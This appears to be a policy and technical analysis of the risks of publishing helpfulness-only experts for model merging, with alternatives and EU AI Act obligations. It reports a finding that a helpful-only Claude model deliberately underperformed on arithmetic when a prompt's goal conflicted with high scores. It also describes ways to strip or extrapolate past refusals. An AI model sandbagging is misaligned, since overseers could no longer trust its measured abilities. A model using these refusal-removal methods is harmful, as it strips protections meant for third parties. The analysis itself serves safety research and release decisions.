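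Since unskilled people account for most of the change in access, the added risk depends heavily on how much harm a compliant model lets them do. The best direct evidence comes from a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

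Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

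The difference between a helpfulness expert and an ordinary aligned assistant would probably be smaller than the difference found in the trial, because the trial compared having a model with having none. An ordinary aligned assistant would also explain much of the routine laboratory technique.

But the result offers only weak reassurance. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial can't show whether models would help a real attacker obtain them. The trial used models from mid-2025, and some of the failures came from wrong genetic sequences and reagents that those models suggested. Better models could avoid these mistakes. Hong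 and colleagues advise against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also covers a kind of harm that requires hands-on skill, whereas in hacking the model can do much of the work itself. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October 2026 that they had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes, published but not yet delivered to users, into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers were specialists, so this doesn't show that a novice could do the same, but it shows how much of the labour an open model can now take over. Other harms require only the model's output. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to evidence cited by Casper and colleagues. A compliant language model could write threats or encourage self-harm for anyone who asked.

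### When the expert changes the outcome

The added risk depends mainly on whether the raw pre-trained model is already public and how much harm a version that complies with harmful requests could do. Here, a model is "hazardous" if such a version would substantially help people do serious harm, beyond the help they can already get elsewhere.

| | Low capability | Hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|
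| **Pre-trained model public** | Little change beyond careless use | Easier access for unskilled people |
| **Pre-trained model private** | A small change | The largest change |

Most published merging experiments use low-capability models whose pre-trained versions are public. An attacker has better options than the helpfulness expert, and anyone who wants that expert can train something like it. The remaining risk is mostly that someone deploys the helpfulness expert by mistake.

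If the pre-trained model is private, releasing the expert gives people something to modify besides the aligned assistant. This still makes little difference to serious misuse if the model is weak. A designer who keeps the pre-trained model private also can't publish adapters trained directly on it for people to use locally, because they would need that model to run them.

If the pre-trained version of a hazardous model is public, the designer has already taken the larger risk, because skilled groups can build a compliant assistant with or without the expert. But the expert may still add risk, because later training can add a great deal of capability. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to such training, since both use the same base model, and reports more than double the performance on tests of exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model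 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company found the model capable enough at hacking to delay releasing its parameters by two weeks while it worked on safeguards. If a designer gave a helpfulness expert similar training, recipients would get abilities that they could otherwise get from the pre-trained model only by repeating that training. An aligned assistant with the same training would also have those abilities, so compared with releasing that assistant, releasing the expert saves people the work of removing refusals. This matters most for hacking, provided the assistant would have refused to help with it.

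Releasing the helpfulness expert adds the most risk when the model is hazardous and its pre-trained version is private, because a version that complies with harmful requests is then both valuable and otherwise unavailable. Other open models may catch up within months, but AISI regards those months as time for defenders to prepare, and publishing the expert would give them less time. Releasing the ordinary assistant is also hard to justify in this case. If a worst-case test shows that the assistant would be dangerous with its safeguards removed, the designer shouldn't publish either the assistant or the expert.

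The choice between an ordinary release and shipping the experts is decisive only when the ordinary release is acceptable because few people would remove its safeguards. Few cases currently meet that condition, because safeguards are so easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that even the best tamper-resistant models withstand only several hundred training steps when independent teams attack them. If tamper resistance improves, fewer people will be able to turn an aligned assistant into a compliant one, so p will fall. But q will stay high as long as the download includes an expert that already complies. Better protection for ordinary releases would therefore increase the added risk of shipping the experts.

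## What can a designer release instead?

A designer who doesn't publish a helpfulness-only expert can still let users shape a model's behavior. The alternatives differ mainly in what ends up on the user's computer, which matters because users can inspect, subtract or further train anything stored there.

### Keeping the experts on a server

Hosted merging offers nearly the same choice as the original scheme without handing over any files. If the experts are adapters, the server doesn't need a separate merged model for each user. For an input u, a layer of the mixture computes

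W₀u + λ·Δ_help·u + (1−λ)·Δ_harm·u,

so one copy of the starting model and two adapters can serve people with different values of λ at the same time.

If the designer hosts the merged model, the user receives only text, and so cannot run an expert alone or subtract mixtures to recover one. The designer can also restrict the permitted mixtures further after seeing misuse, close an account, or screen requests and answers with classifiers. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that only developers who keep a model behind an interface can use such classifiers, and that people have found easy ways around them. Hosted merging protects the helpfulness expert well, but someone may still trick a permitted mixture into giving a harmful answer.

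If the designer hosts the model, users can't work offline, keep their preferences private or add experts from other sources, and they may have wanted the files for those reasons. The designer also has to decide where to clamp the range of trade-offs users can choose. Tsoi and Dönmez say that which trade-offs to offer is a governance question beyond the scope of their research, but a designer who hosts the model can at least enforce the limits they choose.

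### Publishing a few finished models

If users need model files, the simplest release is one finished model that gives everyone the same balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. A single mixture doesn't reveal its experts, as long as the designer publishes the multiplied-out parameters.

To give users some choice, the designer can train a separate model for each approved balance, perhaps one "cautious" and one "balanced". This doesn't require training a helpfulness-only model, so there isn't one to leak.

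Models trained separately for each trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness don't reveal the experts the way merged models do. Merged models all lie on a straight line in parameter space, with the helpfulness expert at one end. Each separately trained model is optimized for w·helpfulness + (1−w)·harmlessness, and as w changes, the resulting parameters usually follow a curve.

Suppose helpfulness training alone would end at the toy parameters (4, 0) and harmlessness training alone at (0, 2). Each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best point. The helpfulness reward is three times as sensitive to the first parameter as the harmlessness reward is, and the two are equally sensitive to the second. The best parameters for a share w are then

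θ(w) = (12w/(1+2w), 2(1−w)).

This gives (3, 1) at w = 0.5 and (2.25, 1.4) at w = 0.3. A recipient who applies the recovery formula for merged models gets 3.5·(3, 1) − 2.5·(2.25, 1.4) = (4.875, 0) instead of (4, 0). They can't correct the error without knowing how sensitive each reward is to each parameter, and a real model has billions of parameters.

But the recovered model, though inexact, still lies in the right direction. If both rewards had been equally sensitive to every change in the model, the models would have lain on a straight line and the recovery would have been exact. *Bone Soups* relies on such approximate recovery. Publishing only one model avoids the problem. A designer who publishes several models from the same starting model should extrapolate from them and test the result before the release.

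Separate training also costs more and gives users fewer settings to choose from. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how far users end up from the balance they want if they take the nearest available model. Compared with a model trained directly for the target, the average gap in helpfulness score was 1.06 with six trained models and 2.01 with three. The gap in harm score rose from 2.32 to 2.79. Both sets included the helpfulness-only model. A cautious designer would leave that model out, so users who wanted the most helpful settings would end up even further from their target.

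The designer may also find few balances worth approving. Of the models trained in that experiment, only the one trained purely for harmlessness had an average score on the harmless side of the cost scale. Starting from a safer model than Alpaca-7B would probably produce more acceptable balances.

Better training can reduce what users give up at each balance. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model per balance. At each training step, they compute the parameter change that would most improve each objective and add these changes, weighted by the chosen shares. They then adjust the sum towards a direction that helps both objectives, capping the adjustment so that it can't give either objective more influence than its share. They compared this method with two others on BeaverTails, using four small open-weight models. At a helpfulness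 share of 0.8, their models' answers won between 53 and 77 percent of comparisons when GPT-5.1 was the judge and put harmlessness first.

Chen and colleagues trained at shares from 0.2 to 0.8, never at 1, and published only the models that passed their safety tests. A designer can test every finished model before release because there are few of them. Users who merge experts themselves can create a mixture that nobody has tested.

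### Experts with a safety floor

A designer who still wants users to merge on their own machines can train every expert to be harmless. One expert might learn to give concise answers and another to give detailed ones. Users then set the merging weights to adjust traits such as tone, length and level of expertise, like the six preferences in Personalized Soups. They hold all the experts, but each expert refuses dangerous requests when run alone.

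The floor also extends to mixtures, under one assumption. Let S(θ) be a model's average safety score on a set of prompts, and suppose that every expert scores at least s. If linear mode connectivity holds for S, then for all coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one,

S(Σᵢ λᵢ·θᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ·S(θᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ·s = s.

The first inequality is the hypothesis. The second follows from replacing each expert's score with the minimum, and the final equality holds because the coefficients sum to one.

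If two experts score 0.95 and 0.99, an even mixture scores at least 0.5·0.95 + 0.5·0.99 = 0.97, and no permitted mixture scores below 0.95. Unlike a clamp, this guarantee doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, because even the worst permitted choice is an expert the designer has already tested.

The guarantee depends on the hypothesis, which Rame and colleagues state for the rewards the experts were trained on. Here, safety is only one part of each expert's reward, so the designer has to check some mixtures to see whether the hypothesis also holds for safety scores. Some of Tsoi and Dönmez's merges scored slightly lower than it implies. If mixtures can fall short by up to δ, the floor drops from s to s − δ. For example, if every expert scores at least 0.95 and mixtures can fall short by up to 0.02, the guaranteed score is only 0.93.

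The inequality also concerns average scores, which can hide a failure on one topic. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring every expert to meet the minimum score on each topic separately. If the hypothesis holds for each topic, the inequality then does too.

The guarantee doesn't cover coefficients outside the permitted range, where linear mode connectivity would give an upper bound on safety but no lower bound. Suppose a user computes θ′ = 2·θ_A − θ_B, where expert A scores 0.95 on safety and expert B scores 0.99. Expert A is then the midpoint between θ′ and expert B. If linear mode connectivity also held between θ′ and expert B, it would require 0.95 ≥ 0.5·S(θ′) + 0.5·0.99, so S(θ′) could be at most 0.91.

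How much safety a user can subtract also depends on whether the experts share it. In a simplified picture, each expert is the starting model plus a safety change common to all the experts and a style change of its own. Subtracting one expert from another cancels the safety change and leaves only a difference in style. But a user who also has the starting model from before safety training can isolate the safety change and reverse it. The designer can make this harder by training the starting model for safety before making the experts, and keeping the original private. Each expert's training should still include harmlessness data, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

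The main drawback of a safety floor is that a toxicologist or crime novelist who gets too many refusals can't turn harmlessness down with a slider. The designer also can't safely add a dial from "safe" to "extra cautious", because the difference between its two ends is a harmlessness direction that a user could subtract. Even with a safety floor, someone could still train the refusals away, as they could with any open-weight assistant.

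### Choosing which qualities get a dial

A designer who limits the dials needs to know which ones users would miss. Tsoi and Dönmez propose two measurements that take few resources and can be made before training on preferences. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer on one objective is the worse answer on the other. The score correlation is the correlation between a reward model's scores on the two objectives, measured on the reference model's answers to a set of prompts. The reference model is the one from which preference training will start. A low conflict rate and a high correlation suggest that one model can serve both objectives without a dial.

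They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated on several qualities. They paired helpfulness with each of the other qualities, trained models at several balances between the two, and counted how often both scores were better than the reference model's.

| Paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Balances where both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | All |
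| Coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | All |
| Complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.162 | 0.226 | Only at a helpfulness share of 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 0.162 | 0.774 | None |

The conflict rates for longer and shorter answers add up to 1 because reversing the preferred length reverses every verdict. The shorter answer was less helpful in 77 percent of pairs, so people who want brevity have to give up some helpfulness, and a dial lets them decide how much. Correctness needs no dial, since hardly anyone would gain from turning it down. Chen and colleagues' data on summaries also supports a dial for length, since annotators judged the longer summary better in 60 percent of 92,858 comparisons.

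The measurements failed to predict the results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a correlation above 0.8 with helpfulness and a conflict rate below 0.2, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference model on the second quality. Repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words, probably explain part of this. A designer should therefore prefer human ratings and check for length and repetition before deciding that two objectives conflict.

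This method can't determine whether users should have a dial for harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness clearly compete, so the measurements would probably show that users would benefit from a choice between them. But they don't measure the harm to other people if a user chooses badly. A downloadable release should include a dial only if users would benefit from it and no setting endangers anyone else. A length dial meets both conditions, but a harmlessness dial fails the second.

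### One model that takes the preference as input

A designer can avoid merging by training one model to follow a preference written in its prompt. *MetaAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the instructions that precede a conversation into two parts, one for the company that provides the model and one for the user. Each part can give priority to safety, to helpfulness, or to neither. This makes nine combinations, and a fixed table determines which answer is right when the two parts conflict.

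To teach the model these settings, the researchers took 8,000 harmful requests from the Safe RLHF data, each with a harmful answer, and had GPT-4 write a harmless alternative to each answer. They then trained the model on 14,400 examples in which the right answer depended on the setting, and under some settings it was the harmful one.

On harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench, a 13-billion-parameter version of the model scored 4.69 out of 5 for helpfulness when told to put helpfulness first and 1.04 when told to put safety first. The researchers recommend that a company running the model on a server write its part of the instructions to favour safety, but a user who downloads the model writes both parts. A single downloaded model can therefore give the user the equivalent of a helpfulness-only expert in response to a one-sentence instruction.

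A designer can leave that setting out of training. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size on harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with harmless answers. When told to put helpfulness first, it scored only 1.03 on the harmful requests. The examples of harmless answers appear to matter, because another version trained only on harmless requests scored 2.72 under the same instruction. Both models started from Llama 2.

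Refusal training made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse, though. With helpfulness first, judges preferred the refusing model's answers on these requests to those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the version trained only on harmless requests. Neither model had learned to follow preference settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with many style settings and no harmful one would lose as much.

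Users would give up little personalization under such a design. The MetaAlign data covers more than 12,000 preferences, many tied to a user's background, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 4.98 out of 5 for fitting its answers to the user. Users would lose the ability to add experts from elsewhere, and they may find the model less responsive to preferences unlike those in its training data. A prompt can't switch on a setting that the model never learned, but a jailbreak or further training may still get past the refusals.

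### Parameters that resist merging

Some researchers have looked for ways to publish a model that people can run but can't merge. *Do Not Merge My Model!* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MergeBarrier, which changes a model's parameters without noticeably changing its behaviour. Averaging the changed parameters with another model's then produces nonsense.

Because an attention layer's output depends on a product of two matrices, W_q·W_kᵀ, MergeBarrier can multiply both by an orthogonal matrix P, for which P·Pᵀ is the identity, without changing the product:

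(W_q·P)(W_k·P)ᵀ = W_q·P·Pᵀ·W_kᵀ = W_q·W_kᵀ.

The separate matrices no longer align with those of other models derived from the same base, which breaks linear mode connectivity. In the feed-forward layers, the method replaces the original calculation with a polynomial approximation, and the designer publishes only the polynomial's coefficients.

The merged models failed almost completely. Li and colleagues used one common method to merge a mathematics model with a general assistant. The merged model solved 62.17 percent of school mathematics problems when the mathematics model was unprotected, and none when it was protected. On its own, the protected mathematics model scored 57.88 percent, just below the original's 58.76 percent.

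That second result is why MergeBarrier doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues want to stop free riders from copying an owner's specialized model into their own. A person who wants harmful answers doesn't need to merge anything, because the protected helpfulness expert works by itself. Protecting each expert separately would also stop ordinary users from merging them. The designer could keep the experts mergeable by applying the same P to both, since their attention matrices would still line up, but the download would still include the helpfulness expert.

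The method might be more useful for a designer who publishes several permitted mixtures. Giving each one a different P would prevent a recipient from recovering the experts by simply subtracting one mixture from another. Li and colleagues didn't test this use, and a recipient with the starting model might be able to estimate P by comparing its attention matrices with those of a released mixture, which would undo much of the protection. In their tests, merged models kept on average 8.3 times as much accuracy without protection as with the full method. The ratio was 7.2 when only the feed-forward layers were protected and 3.8 when only the attention layers were.

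### A starting model with less hazardous knowledge

All the options that give users files depend at least partly on refusals, which further training can remove. But if the developer filters text about, say, dangerous biology out of the starting model's pre-training data, an expert without refusals can give users less information on that subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted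 up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best protections added after pre-training could withstand.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens set back learning about medicine as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000. Filtering documents was like cutting it by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, so a designer can combine filtering with a safety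 floor.

A newer experiment shows that filtering alone can be fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of them for one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

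| Protection, at about one billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pre-training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the number of tokens an attacker needs about twentyfold, from a hundred thousand to two million, and the increase was greater for larger models. It had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology questions. Two million tokens is still a small amount of data, roughly the length of twenty novels.

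The tests measured different things, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found. Glarou and Jaggi counted their attack as successful once the model predicted medical text well. O'Brien and colleagues used expert questions, and answering those correctly probably requires more learning. They also used larger models and a different subject. On medical questions, the suppressed model in *DETER* was still worse than the filtered one when the attack ended. Neither experiment shows how well a frontier model would resist such an attack.

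Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous material placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Other protections helped against this, but none that they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous material in the prompt. Filtering is poorly suited to harms that need little special knowledge, such as threats. Removing what makes a model useful for hacking could also make it worse at ordinary programming.

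Filtering a subject out of the pre-training data still lets users adjust every setting, and only those who need that subject lose much. The larger obstacle is that filtering has to happen before pre-training. Most designers of merging schemes fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, so they can start from a filtered model only if a suitable one exists. Filtering also helps little if an equally capable unfiltered model is already public.

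### Combining the options

If the designer can host the model, hosted merging gives users the most choice over the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. For a downloadable release, the strongest combination is a set of experts with a safety floor, built on a model whose pre-training data was filtered. Ordinary users could then merge freely within the permitted range, and someone who trained the refusals away would get a model with less knowledge of the filtered topics. A designer who can't filter the pre-training data can still publish experts with a safety floor, a few tested models, or one model with only safe settings. These options wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but they would keep the helpfulness-only expert out of the download.

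| Option | What the user holds | Protection that survives possession | Personalization lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted merging with a clamp | Only the outputs | The experts stay out of reach, though jailbreaks may work on permitted mixtures | Offline use, privacy and outside experts |
| One fixed mixture, or a few separately trained models | Finished models | No exact recovery of a helpfulness expert, though extrapolating between several models may reduce safety | All balances except the published ones |
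| Experts with a safety floor | Every expert | Each expert refuses when run alone, and permitted mixtures should too, until someone trains the refusals away | Any control over harmlessness |
| One model that takes the preference as input | One model with all its settings | Refusals under every setting, but only if training left out the harmful one | Outside experts and unfamiliar preferences |
| Merge-resistant parameters | Working experts that don't merge | None against running the helpfulness expert alone | Merging itself, unless the experts share one transformation |
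| Filtered pre-training data | Experts with less hazardous knowledge | Missing knowledge, until someone retrains the model or supplies the information | Expertise in the filtered subject |

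## How do developers and regulators treat helpful-only models and merges?

Large laboratories already make helpful-only models, mainly to find out what their systems could help an attacker do, and they appear to guard these models closely. In its code of practice for the most advanced models, the European Union encourages this kind of testing and expects developers to protect the model files. A person who fine-tunes or merges a smaller open-weight model has far fewer duties, because the EU's test for modified models depends mostly on how much computing power the modification used.

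### Why laboratories make helpful-only models

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't see how well it could have answered, so developers often test a version without the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots saved during training, including ordinary assistants, helpful-only models and the final release candidate. Anthropic wanted to track how capabilities related to catastrophic risks changed during training, so it needed helpful-only versions well before the end. It describes these as models from which it removed safeguards and harmlessness training. That description could cover both a model that never had harmlessness training and one trained to comply with harmful requests.

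*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It lists methods that companies disclose for biological tests, including using helpful-only variants, giving the model tools and giving it more time to reason. All of these should raise the model's score and so help testers find the most it can do.

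Some people outside the laboratories also use helpful-only models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. Participants in such a trial only need to talk to the model, so the company doesn't have to share its parameters. The indicator lists no such trial for the other six companies it covers.

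The 2026 fellowship researchers, who tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models, mention another use for such models: they might be more willing than an ordinary assistant to help train a new model with different values. The researchers also found that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on arithmetic more often than the ordinary version when a system prompt set a goal that high scores would frustrate. A developer who relies on a helpful-only model's scores could therefore underestimate what the model can do, especially if it still refuses some requests.

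OpenAI kept its refusal-free versions of gpt-oss private. Releasing separate experts for merging gives every user a similar kind of model, even though users need it only to make the merged one.

### What merging researchers publish

Academic researchers have different incentives, since other scientists expect to be able to repeat their experiments. Liang and colleagues state that the code for their preference vectors is public. Their paper begins with a warning that it contains offensive or harmful examples, but the warning doesn't address what someone could do with the code.

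The paper's method needs a deliberately harmful model, so a complete implementation has to include the steps for making one. Releasing those steps probably adds little risk by itself, because a competent programmer could make the model from the paper's description. Releasing the finished model, or a vector made from it, would let the recipient skip the training.

When a project calls itself open, its designer should state which of these the release includes: code, a helpfulness reward model or the helpfulness expert. Publishing code saves the recipient some programming. Publishing the reward model also gives them a training signal, which may favour compliance with dangerous requests. Publishing the expert gives them a working model.

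Researchers who publish models disagree about how cautious to be. Zhao and Dong released Jinx, which they trained to answer everything, while Chen and colleagues published only the models that passed their safety tests. A merging project could follow Chen and colleagues' policy, but its helpfulness expert would have to pass the tests when run alone.

### Giving evaluators the least restricted version

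The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) falls into this category. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item written before enforcement began, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

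The code explicitly mentions helpful-only models. According to an online copy of the English text, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. They must also provide the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". Teams that evaluate the model before release should get similar access where appropriate, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Signatories must also budget for engineers who check whether refusals have artificially lowered the scores.

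The words "if it exists" mean that a developer doesn't have to train a helpful-only model for this purpose. The code also makes an exception for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. Developers can give evaluators access through an online interface, on the developer's premises, on hardware the developer supplies, or by public download, "as appropriate". The code therefore permits public download but doesn't require it. If a helpful-only model poses serious risks, it would be hard to argue that public download was appropriate when a few evaluators could have used an interface.

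Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt the files, limit who can reach them, and run background checks on staff with access. One threat they must plan for is a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. If an unauthorized person copies the parameters, the developer must report the breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

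These security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for public download, an exemption that would cover almost all the models in the published merging experiments. The duties also end once the developer makes the parameters public. A developer who publishes an assistant but keeps its helpful-only version private might claim that the duties have ended for both. However, under the code's glossary, "model" refers to whichever versions the context requires, so the safer reading is that the unpublished version still needs protection.

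When a signatory assesses systemic risk, the code's glossary definition of "model" includes the most advanced versions and their counterparts with few or no safety mitigations, so a company couldn't leave a helpfulness expert out of the assessment by calling it a component. Under the code, safeguards should also be robust enough against attacks such as further fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The code doesn't discuss experts that users merge, but a company's case for releasing a dangerous model would be very weak if it depended on refusals and the same download contained a version without them.

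### When a modifier becomes the provider

Most merging schemes start from somebody else's model, which raises the question of who is responsible for the merged model. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the person or organization that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover people who modify an existing model.

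The European Commission (2025) considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The guidelines include a rough formula for training compute, C ≈ 6·P·D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a designer then fine-tunes an expert on 100 million tokens.

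| Step | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Training the starting model | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| One third of that, the threshold for a modifier | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning one expert | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Merging two experts | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Training the expert takes about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold computation. Preference training involves some computation that the formula omits, but far too little to reach the threshold. Merging takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, about one ten-trillionth of the threshold in total, and involves no training.

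If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Even the lower threshold is about 8,000 times the compute that the expert in the example needs. By this test, neither the designer who fine-tunes someone else's model nor the user who merges the experts becomes a provider.

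The Commission justifies the test by arguing that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But compute is a poor measure of a change in safety, because removing refusals takes little of it. An expert could use a tiny fraction of the original compute and still add risk, so a model can change significantly without reaching the threshold.

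The Commission's documents leave some doubt about which would prevail. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so a smaller modification that significantly changes systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. It also says the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A designer who releases a helpful-only version of a very capable model therefore can't be certain that staying below the compute threshold keeps them from counting as a provider, although it probably does for now.

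The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also lists guidelines on the scope of general-purpose models dated 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the originals. That could be a revision or a wrong year, so a designer should check the current version before relying on the 2025 figures.

### If the designer trained the starting model

The situation changes if the designer is also the provider of the starting model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions merging as one reason separate models are hard to tell apart. The experts and any mixtures the provider makes would therefore count as versions of one model, and the provider's duties would cover all of them.

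Different rules apply when "another actor" modifies the model. To decide who modified it, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface. In hosted merging, the designer holds the parameters and performs the merge, so the mixture probably remains the designer's responsibility even though the user chose λ. In user-side merging, the user controls both the parameters and the merge. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, reports that in a newer document the Commission also considers who has operational control of the modified system.

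Moving the merge to the user's computer may thus relieve the designer of responsibility for that particular mixture, but the designer remains responsible for the experts they published. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the organization that uploads it remains the provider even if another company runs the repository.

Many academic projects may fall outside these rules altogether. Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market only by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away for free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission (2025) quoted in a consultation on the guidelines, also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A university group that publishes experts purely for science could argue that it never placed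 them on the market, but a company that releases the same files to attract customers would have a much weaker argument.

Some models are also too small for some or all of these rules to apply. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP, and one of its examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, used only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example above exceeds this threshold, but its training compute is about one-sixteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Its provider would have to meet documentation and copyright requirements, but would not have to assess whether a version without refusals could help with an attack. If someone else turned it into a helpfulness expert, these rules would probably not require anyone to make that assessment.

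Merging can complicate the compute calculation for larger models. When a model is made by combining parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. The guidelines don't explicitly address shared pre-training, but for two experts from one starting model, the sensible total is one pre-training run plus both fine-tuning runs. Counting the pre-training twice would turn a starting model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a mixture of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, even though the second pre-training run never happened. If the two models were pre-trained separately, both runs should count because both took place.

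### The open-source exemption

Providers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need a representative there. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, and a provider can't avoid that classification by promising to add safeguards.

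To qualify, a provider has to publish the parameters and let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Releasing both experts for download can qualify, but hosted merging doesn't because the parameters stay on the designer's server. Hosted merging is the safer way to offer a mixing slider, yet it may require more documentation. The difference is modest and doesn't justify publishing a dangerous expert.

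The European Commission allows reasonable security measures, such as checking the identity of people who download the model. Such checks might discourage someone acting on impulse. But the licence must let recipients pass the model on, so a verified user could legally give the helpfulness expert to people who haven't been checked.

### Can a licence forbid certain mixtures?

A designer might add a licence term that prohibits users from merging the experts with λ above 0.5 or running the helpfulness expert alone. The term can at least warn honest users, and a company's lawyers may insist that staff obey it. Adding it could also make the designer ineligible for the open-source exemption.

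A cap on λ would probably disqualify a licence, because the Commission interprets the right to modify a model as a right to alter it without payment "or other restrictions". A ban on sharing the helpfulness expert separately would probably disqualify it too, because the Commission lists bans on distributing a model's components among the disqualifying terms.

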